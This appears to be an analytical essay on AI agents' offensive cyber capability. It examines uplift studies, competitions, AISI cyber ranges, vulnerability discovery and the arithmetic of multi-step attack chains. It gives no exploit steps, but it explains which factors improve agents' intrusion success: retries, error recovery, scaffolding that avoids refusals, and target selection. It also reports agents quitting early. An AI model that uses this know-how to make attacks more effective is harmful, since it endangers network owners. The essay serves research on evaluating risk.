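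Refusals are another difference. In the first study, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. A person whose chatbot refuses may give up on a challenge that the model could have solved. Refusals can also depend on the scaffold. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, found that Claude Code refused their security task when running Claude Sonnet 4, but the same model did the work inside ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built.

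People also get bored, and volunteers in a trial have less reason to persist than a criminal does. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had experience of uplift studies. The problems they described included participants whose motives differ from those of real attackers and participants who barely know how to use a chatbot. One interviewee thought that a novice who showed no uplift today might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Agents do not get bored, but some still stop early. In the test by Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes, whereas the human professionals had been asked to work for at least ten hours.

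### A two-by-two experiment

Two of these changes, the newer model and the move from chatbot to agent, happened together. To separate them, researchers would need results for all four combinations. RAND's studies supply two:

| | Chatbot, with a person carrying out the attack | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (2025) | Nearly everyone failed the harder chains | Unknown |
| Newer model (2026) | Unknown | Solved every challenge |

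Ideally, researchers would randomly assign novices to the four groups, plus a fifth group without AI to measure uplift. The novices in the agent groups would start the agent themselves. Everyone would get the same challenges on fresh machines, the same time limit, and payment for finishing. Both agent groups would use the same scaffold, and the researchers would arrange with the developers to keep refusals equal across the groups. Because the two known results are near 0% and 100%, 40 people per group would be enough to show which of them each unknown result is closer to.

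The two unknown cells could come out in four ways:

| Older model as agent | Newer model as chatbot | What made the difference | Meaning for the restoration claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Letting the model act | Supports it: the older model already had the knowledge, and as an agent it took over the person's work |
| Fails | Succeeds | The newer model | Weakens it: better assistance was enough, so the uplift argument may cover these attacks |
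| Fails | Fails | Both changes together | Supports it: even with a newer model, people could not do what the agent did |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Either change alone | Leaves it true of agents but less important, since people could manage with a better chatbot |

If both failed, it would still be unclear what the older agent lacked. Researchers could then give it an expert's notes on the vulnerabilities, but no plan of attack. If it then succeeded, it had lacked domain knowledge; if it still failed, it probably lacked agentic competence.

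If people succeed with the newer chatbot, the researchers would also have to record whether the person or the chatbot chose each step, because a chatbot can do the planning while a person only types in its commands. No result in the table could establish the strict form of premise 4, that agentic competence in networks always comes with competence elsewhere, because every task in the experiment is a cyberattack.

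The experiment gets harder to run as time passes. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw refusals increase from nominally the same model and could no longer get the earlier version. A trial that takes months requires developers to keep old versions available and unchanged.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released over eighteen months, on the same two cyber ranges. This isolates the effect of newer models on agents' performance, but the comparison doesn't include people attempting the same ranges with chatbots.

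### Who did the planning in security competitions

Some evidence on the older model, Opus 4.1, as an agent comes from a university competition with 17 newly written challenges. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant with several Claude models. They also gave the challenges to four agent scaffolds running the same models. The best combination, a proprietary scaffold with Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 and scored high enough to place second among the human teams. The run took about four hours and cost less than $100. With Opus 4.1, which RAND's participants had used as a chatbot, the same scaffold solved 10 and Claude Code solved 8.

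So at least one of the 2025 models was quite capable when allowed to act. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they had up to three attempts at each challenge and the second-place result came from the best of twelve combinations. Separate puzzles also require less planning than a complete attack chain.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5, another model from the RAND trial, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. It outscored five of the ten human professionals in ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in a simpler scaffold. The choice of scaffold might therefore determine the result in the older-agent cell. Lin and colleagues say that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution without adding cybersecurity knowledge, which suggests that GPT-5 had knowledge it couldn't use in the weaker scaffolds.

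Scaffolding was not the only limit on earlier agents. Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only competition in June 2025, where it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. If Claude had lacked only the means to act, it should not have stalled like that.

The chat logs from the university competition are harder to reconcile with the restoration claim, because they cast doubt on its first premise, that the human supplies the agentic competence. Before the competition, most players said they would work with the AI by trial and error. Once it began, their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the AI to solve it. When the AI suggested a command, the typical player returned its output 23 seconds later, and players rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggestions. In such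 exchanges, the AI did most of the planning. The challenge author reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

Players with little experience of AI succeeded in 27% of the attempts whose outcome was known, compared with 62% for experienced users. On hard challenges, players who knew little about security left out important context and then followed a wrong idea for too long. Stronger players contributed hypotheses and relevant results of their own. Tang and colleagues conclude that the human was often the bottleneck. The agents' scores support this, although players were not randomly assigned to chatbots or agents.

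Larger competitions provide better statistics but less evidence about whether humans or agents did the planning. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran one called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used agents under human oversight. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, the AI teams' average solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Some of the overall 3.2-fold difference probably reflects which teams entered each group, because teams chose whether to use AI and more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing.

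The company concludes that AI is most valuable when people who understand the problem direct it. That may be right, but a solve rate does not show whether the person or the agent chose the approach. Its 2026 data have the same limitation. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in that year's competition had agent accounts, which submitted only 4.2% of all solutions. That figure would not include solutions that an AI produced but a person submitted from an ordinary account.

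Tang and colleagues recorded what people added in one small test. The developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching who could intervene. They solved two more, which raised the score to first place. In one of these, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, on a machine that had none. The person told it to study the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code, and the agent did the rest of the work.

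## Planning over many steps and recovering from errors

An intrusion into a company network can have dozens of steps, and an agent may never finish if it gets stuck at any one of them, as the competition agent did on the machine without a display.

### Why a chain is harder than its parts

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If any failure is final, the agent has to get every step right at the first try. The chance of that is

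0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

so an agent that rarely fails at a single step still fails at about four attacks in five.

Now suppose the agent notices every failure and retries the step once. It fails a step only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.0025)³² ≈ 0.92.

Some failures are irreversible, for instance when the agent crashes the machine it was working from. If a tenth of failures are like this, the agent passes a step either at the first try or by retrying after a reversible failure. The chance of passing is 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.99275, and

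0.99275³² ≈ 0.79.

An unnoticed failure is as damaging as an irreversible one, because the agent never retries it. Even with unlimited retries, the chance of passing a step rises only to 0.95 / (1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.995, and the chance of finishing to about 85%.

Domain knowledge improves these odds by making a first failure less likely, and recovery improves them by letting the agent continue after one. To reach 79% without recovery, the agent would have to fail at 0.7% of steps instead of 5%, so it would need enough extra knowledge to avoid about six in every seven errors. No textbook could supply all of that knowledge, because some errors come from facts about one particular network that nobody outside it knows. An agent that can recover can learn those facts from its failed attempts.

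These figures assume that tries are independent, so each one has a 95% chance of success whatever happened before. Real failures are not independent. If half of them happen because the agent lacks some piece of knowledge, a second try at those steps fails for the same reason, and retrying raises the chance of finishing to only 43% instead of 92%. Dependence can also raise the chance of finishing. An agent that misunderstands the network in 5% of its runs and fails at every step in those runs, but makes no mistakes in the other 95%, still has a 95% success rate at each step and finishes 95% of its attacks.

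### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps with known success rates, so researchers usually measure the length of the whole task. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

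Kwa and colleagues set out the method for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes it, they fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. P is 0.8 when β · log₂(h/t) is about 1.39. For a hypothetical h of 60 minutes and β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

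AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the same idea to self-contained cyber tasks. Experts completed over a third of the tasks while being timed, and the times for the rest are estimates. With a limit of 2.5 million *tokens* (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Horizons had been doubling every few months, and the suite is now too easy to measure the strongest models. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six every time.

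The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In Ord's model the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task (counted in human minutes), however far it has already got. This *constant hazard* makes success decay like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

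P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. For an agent with half-life h, the 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is h · log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon.

Ord's rationale is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The 32-step chain with final failures fits this description and has a half-life of about 13.5 steps. Ord thought a constant hazard suggested that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, although he called the evidence for the model only suggestive. The inference about recovery seems weak, because the chain with one retry also has a constant hazard, at 0.25% per step instead of 5%. Better recovery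 therefore lengthens the half-life without changing the shape of the curve.

The model has held up only roughly. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where Ord's model implies about three. Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve,

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ),

in which κ = 1 gives Ord's model and a κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. A ratio of four to six between the horizons corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.63 to 0.82, which is inside Hamilton's range for models. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction.

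The difference is small for short tasks and large for long ones. For a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Time a human expert needs | Success with constant hazard | Success with falling hazard (κ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 4% |

An attacker who can repeat an eight-hour task cheaply would expect one success in about 256 attempts under Ord's original model and in about 27 under the revised one.

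*Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that an apparent fall in hazard over time doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because the same data would result if some tasks suited the agent better than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 15 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is then 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give 20% at two. The hazard appears to fall, even though it is constant within each task, because the long tasks that the agent completes are almost all ones that suit it.

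*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length within families of similar tasks, which should remove much of this mixing. Geometric decay, the step-by-step version of Ord's model, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, some strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The comparison included only geometric, threshold and linear curves, so it did not test Hamilton's curve. The results suggest that Ord's model may work better for one kind of task than for a mixture of many.

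An agent could have a long time horizon because it seldom makes mistakes or because it repairs them, so a time horizon is poor evidence of how well an agent recovers from errors.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's ranges come closer to a real intrusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alerts. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

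| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI figure of 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5.

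An agent that finishes six times in ten has to get past each of the 32 steps about 98.4% of the time, counting retries. It could do this by making very few errors or by recovering well from them, and the scores do not separate the two. Six successes in ten are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the table does not establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. If every step carried the same risk, a model that finished three attempts in ten would complete about 18 steps on average. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22, which hints that its failures came late, perhaps at a few hard steps, but ten attempts are too few to be confident of that.

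By the end of the year AISI had a much harder range, called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed, with infrastructure problems ending its twelfth early. If the true success rate were below about 88%, 23 successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. All 23 runs were on the same network, though, so they show reliability on that network, not on networks in general.

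Zero Energy is also the best evidence so far that models can recover from errors. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, and it is hard to see how an agent could work that long on a hardened network without making mistakes. According to AISI's account, quoted by Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Testing a hypothesis can reveal an error before the agent relies on it in later steps.

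The conditions favoured recovery. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Human defenders can make failures irreversible by shutting the agent out. If they did so after half of the failures in the invented 32-step attack, the agent's chance of finishing would drop from 79% to 43%. AISI's results do not show whether either model could avoid detection.

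### Where attacks still break off

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically built 1,148 small ranges and used them as a benchmark, RangeBench. In each range, the agent must compromise three machines in order, and it cannot reach the second until it controls the first. Four models each tried every range once, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026.

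The results below are from runs in which the agent received the most information about its targets. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the success rate per compromise that would produce the observed number of finished attacks if the second and third compromises were equally hard.

| Model | Made the first compromise | Finished all three | Finished, among runs with a first compromise | Implied success at each later compromise |
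|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 73% |

Between a quarter and a half of the runs that got in therefore failed afterwards, which Jiang and colleagues call the sustained-compromise gap. Most of the gap seems to come from having to succeed two more times, rather than from a special weakness at keeping an attack going. As the last column shows, every model did better at the later compromises than at the first. Some of that is selection, because runs that get past the first machine tend to be on ranges that suit the model.

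Information made a bigger difference. Kimi-K3 finished 15.4% of its attacks when given only the entry address and the objective, and 20.1% when also given a map of the network. When it also received the identity of each target service, its known vulnerabilities and the necessary credentials, it finished 55.7%. The extra information also helped after the first compromise. In a larger set of Kimi-K3's runs, about a third of those that made a first compromise with the least information went on to finish, compared with about three quarters of those with the most.

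This result is weaker evidence against the restoration claim than it first appears. It seems to show that agents mainly lacked knowledge, but much of what Jiang and colleagues supplied was not domain knowledge. Even a specialist doesn't know in advance which services a stranger's network runs. An intruder has to explore the network and remember the results, which is part of agentic competence. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the models' familiarity with particular published vulnerabilities also affects the comparison. A cleaner experiment would give agents the facts about the network in one condition and expert notes on the vulnerabilities in another.

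The time limit may also explain some of the failures. Kimi-K3's median run lasted 45 of the 60 minutes allowed, so many runs must have come close to the limit. GPT-5.6-Luna's median run, by contrast, lasted 27 minutes, and Jiang and colleagues link its low score to stopping early and exploring less.

An agent can also create its own obstacles. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests the offensive security skills of AI models, describes a benchmark of long attack scenarios in newly built environments. Irregular reports that models commonly do well at single tasks but fail at putting tasks in sequence, choosing between branches of a plan, or having to "resolve errors produced by its own actions". This last failure is especially relevant to the chain calculation because when an agent changes a system by mistake and carries on as if it had not, every later step relies on a wrong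 understanding of the system, and the failures are no longer independent. Irregular's article is a working draft and gives no figures for how often this happens.

Later results from the same company suggest that this now happens less often. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% on CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. The newer model had less room to improve on Irregular's short tasks. The success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and stayed at about half in evading defences.

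Small gains in reliability could double an agent's score on long scenarios without any new ability to plan. In a hypothetical scenario of 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 93.7% to 97.4% raises the success rate of the whole scenario from 27% to 59%. Someone who saw only the final scores would see a leap, even though the agent had become only slightly more careful at each step, or slightly better at fixing its errors.

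### More retries: planning or search?

Models also do better when evaluators let them use more computation at run time by working for longer. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models budgets of up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The average run at the full 50 million tokens cost around $10.

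*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones, from several fields. It argues that a score at one fixed budget can understate a model's capability, increasingly so for newer models. On this view, the one-hour limit in RangeBench makes its scores a lower bound on what models can do.

A bigger budget could help in two ways. The agent might simply get more tries, each with the same chance of success, which is search. Or it might learn from each failure, so that the next try is better. Only learning from failure requires much agentic competence.

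Blind retrying also produces a logarithmic curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which is happening. Suppose an agent that learns nothing between tries attempts four tasks, with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per try. On average, it would solve 0.8 of the four tasks with ten tries at each, 1.7 with a hundred, and 2.7 with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in tries adds about one task.

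Comparisons between models are more informative. AISI found that models from before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. It says many earlier models levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead. If a larger budget only allowed more tries, weaker models should also have kept improving, though more slowly. But they may have reached tasks where their chance of success per try was practically zero, which missing domain knowledge could cause as easily as poor planning. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

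McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total budget. Separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on those where the agent works in an environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions. This fits the idea that agents build on their own progress, since a fresh start loses that progress. They used the cyber data only for the budget curves, so this evidence comes mainly from other fields, such as programming and mathematics.

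The most direct test is a small one that Jiang and colleagues ran while building their ranges. An agent that already had working instructions for each vulnerability had failed to carry out 77 attacks. When it was given 100 more turns without guidance, it completed 14 of them (18%). With an equal budget, it completed 31 (40%) when a second agent first examined the record, found the step that had gone wrong and passed on its diagnosis. The second agent could look at evidence from the environment that a real intruder might not have, so the 40% may overstate the benefit of diagnosis in a real attack. But the first agent had the domain knowledge in both conditions, and without the diagnosis it lacked an understanding of its own mistake.

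So recent agents probably do more than search, and on Zero Energy they almost certainly did. But an attacker may not care about the difference, because repeated attempts can make up for an inability to recover. In the 32-step example, an agent that cannot recover finishes 19% of its attacks, but if it can start over, it succeeds at least once in twelve attempts 92% of the time. That matches the success rate of the agent that notices every failure and retries the step, though it takes about 77 tries at individual steps on average instead of 32. *Cost per success*, which AISI describes as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, captures this difference in efficiency well.

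Restarting works this well only if earlier attempts haven't damaged the target or alerted its defenders. A cyber range meets this condition because it resets after every run, but a company that has just fought off eleven intrusions has probably changed its passwords.

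## Adapting to unfamiliar systems

An agent that plans well and repairs its own mistakes can still fail on a network unlike any it knows. This matters to the restoration claim because an agent that faced only familiar systems could rely on stored knowledge.

### How unfamiliar is unfamiliar?

A system can be unfamiliar to an AI agent in very different ways. It may be a new arrangement of familiar parts, a familiar kind of system with an undiscovered flaw, or a kind of system that hardly appears in the model's training data.

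The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a scale for such differences in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *Local generalisation* means handling new cases of a known task, as when an image classifier recognises cats in new photographs. *Broad generalisation* means handling a wide category of related tasks without human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. *Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of extreme generalisation outside biology, and thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level.

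| What is unfamiliar | Invented example | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of known parts | An ordinary office network with its own layout | Local |
| A flaw in a known kind of system | A new mistake in a common file server | Local if it resembles known mistakes, otherwise broad |
| The kind of system | Control software that one factory wrote for itself | Broad if general knowledge of computers still helps, otherwise extreme |

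Broad generalisation stays within one area of activity. The coffee robot need not be able to do household accounts. An agent that could find its way around any network would likewise show broad generalisation. Under the strict form of premise 4, such an agent must also be competent in other areas, but that doesn't follow from Chollet's definitions.

Chollet explains why people are tempted to infer general intelligence from skill at one task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it. A chess program's skill may instead come from its developers. Likewise, a skilled human hacker is almost certainly clever in other ways, but a program that hacks well may not be.

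For this reason Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to its developer as well. If a developer trains a model on dozens of practice networks, the next one is new to the model only in a weak sense. Zero Energy, the hardened range that two OpenAI models solved, comes fairly close to being new in the stronger sense. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models also had no internet access. OpenAI could not have prepared its models for that particular network, but it could have prepared them for company networks in general, and Zero Energy is a company network that follows many standard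 defensive practices.

### What a previously unknown flaw proves

A model that solves a published security puzzle may be remembering the answer. To rule this out, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, had Anthropic's model look for flaws that nobody had reported. They argue that the model must have discovered these flaws rather than remembered them, because its training data did not describe them.

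The researchers gave the model a program and its source code, isolated from other systems, and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers told the model to focus on a different file in each run.

| Program | Age of the flaw | Runs in the whole search | Cost of the whole search |
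|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | 16 years | Several hundred | About $10,000 |

Both searches also found other flaws, including several dozen in OpenBSD. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of other serious flaws. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not check most of them. Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

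The argument achieves its purpose. An intelligence agency might have known about one of these flaws and kept it secret, but then information about it would not have been in the training data either.

The argument establishes only that the model can deal with new *instances* of familiar problems. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are errors in how a program handles memory, which programmers have studied for decades. A model that had learned the pattern from published examples could recognise it in code where everyone else had missed it. That ability is very useful to an attacker, but it may be only local generalisation. Finding a flaw that fits no published category, or one in a type of software the model had barely encountered, would be evidence that it can deal with new *kinds* of problem.

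A flaw's age is also weaker evidence of insight than it seems. A flaw can survive for 27 years because finding it takes unusual insight, or because nobody checked that part of the program closely enough. A flaw in FFmpeg is better evidence, since researchers have tested that program very heavily. Even there, an agent has an advantage unrelated to adaptation, because it never gets bored. These agents could also read the source code, which an intruder often can't do with a company's in-house software.

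Other tests on real software give mixed results. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested nine frontier models, and all were close to perfect on a planted flaw but scored zero on a genuine unseen flaw in a large library. This may not conflict with Anthropic's results. If one run has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw, nine models with one run each would all fail 91% of the time. But the contrast is still a good reason to distrust tests with planted flaws.

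FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges require the agent to find a new flaw, and others allow it to use a known one.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at every level below elite. The difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models, possibly because a problem that is hard for people can still resemble something in a model's training data.

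### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The same checkpoint completed The Last Ones, the simulated office network, in 6 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower has only 7 steps and The Last Ones has 32, so the gap is larger than it looks. If the steps within each range were equally hard, the model's chance of passing one would be

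0.3^(1/7) ≈ 84% in Cooling Tower, compared with 98.4% in The Last Ones.

The model would therefore fail about ten times as often per step in the industrial system. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The margins of error allow a true success rate as high as 65% on Cooling Tower and as low as 26% on The Last Ones, but even at those rates, Cooling Tower's steps would be slightly harder.

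Unfamiliarity is a natural explanation, since people have presumably written far less about industrial control systems than about office networks. But AISI may also have divided the industrial attack into bigger steps. Giving the model good documentation for the equipment would help show which explanation is right.

### What agents overlook

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the best description of how agents fail in unfamiliar systems. It tested six combinations of model and scaffold on 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and on eight simulated company networks. In the hardest condition, the agents received only a starting address. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, found 16% of the web vulnerabilities in an average run and succeeded at 32% of the tasks inside the networks.

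The agents failed mostly because they didn't explore enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by as much as 22 percentage points, so they could exploit many flaws they had not found on their own.

One failure is especially relevant to whether an intruder needs broad abilities. Inside a company's network, the agents took over an internal wiki that contained what they needed to get further, but they didn't search it properly. Any of these models could have understood the wiki's pages, but they lacked a human intruder's habit of reading everything in case it turned out to be useful. A scaffold designed for security testing failed on the same task.

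Results also varied a lot between runs, so whether the agent used an ability it had was partly luck. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web vulnerabilities over three runs, but the published totals imply that it found only 5 of them in all three runs, 12 in two and 14 in just one. In one of the networks, it tried a ready-made tool against a machine and failed, but in another run it wrote its own exploit for the same machine and got in.

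Liu and colleagues allowed at most two hours per task and used older models than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The success rates they report are probably out of date, and the failures they describe may have become rarer.

### Defenders who respond

Most tests don't include defenders who notice the attack and change the network in response. Such a network is unfamiliar in a more demanding way, because what the agent learned an hour ago may no longer be true. AISI's ranges have had no security team.

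In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker's success fell from 100% to zero against the most effective defence. In a military scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when a defender was present. The defender did less well in a business scenario, where the attacker still compromised more than half as many machines as it did without one, at about a third of the speed.

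These large effects may not come from the attacker's inability to adapt. The defenders spent their first minutes fixing weaknesses, and an attacker would also do worse if those weaknesses had been fixed the day before. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting the defender finish, switching it off, and sending a new attacker against the secured network. The defenders also had an easier job than a real security team, because a simulated company has no staff who need the systems a defender shuts down. (One small defender model did lock itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.) The lead researchers work for a company that builds such agents, so they have an interest in the result.

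In practice, automated defence is not yet that advanced. According to Dave Chismon, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built had decoy machines, and some had a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When protective software removed an agent's code, the agent could often change the code and get back in. But agents also repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. It is not very surprising that they adapted well to obstacles that stopped them but badly to those that only reported them, since an agent gets immediate feedback when something blocks it and none when a security team starts watching.

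### Choosing a target

How much adaptation an attacker needs depends on whether the attacker can go elsewhere. Let f be the share of possible targets with a weakness that the agent already knows how to use, a its success rate against those targets, and b its success rate against the rest. Against a target chosen at random, the chance of success is

q = f · a + (1 − f) · b.

Adaptation affects mainly b. Suppose that f is 2% and a is 50% (both numbers are invented).

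| | Agent that cannot adapt (b = 0) | Agent that can (b = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims among 1,000 random targets | 10 | 206 |
| Chance against one target with no familiar weakness | 0% | 20% |

Criminals and spies both gain from adapting to unfamiliar systems, but a spy who wants the files of one well-run ministry can't get them without adapting. A criminal who will take money from anyone can find victims without it, so an argument that AI agents make mass crime worse doesn't need a premise about unfamiliar systems.

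The attacks that defenders reported in autumn 2026 mostly fit the first column. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November NCSC post about criminals and others using agent frameworks. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The agents were fast, cheap to run and exhaustive. They were also easy to detect, but this matters less to an attacker who can move on to another company.

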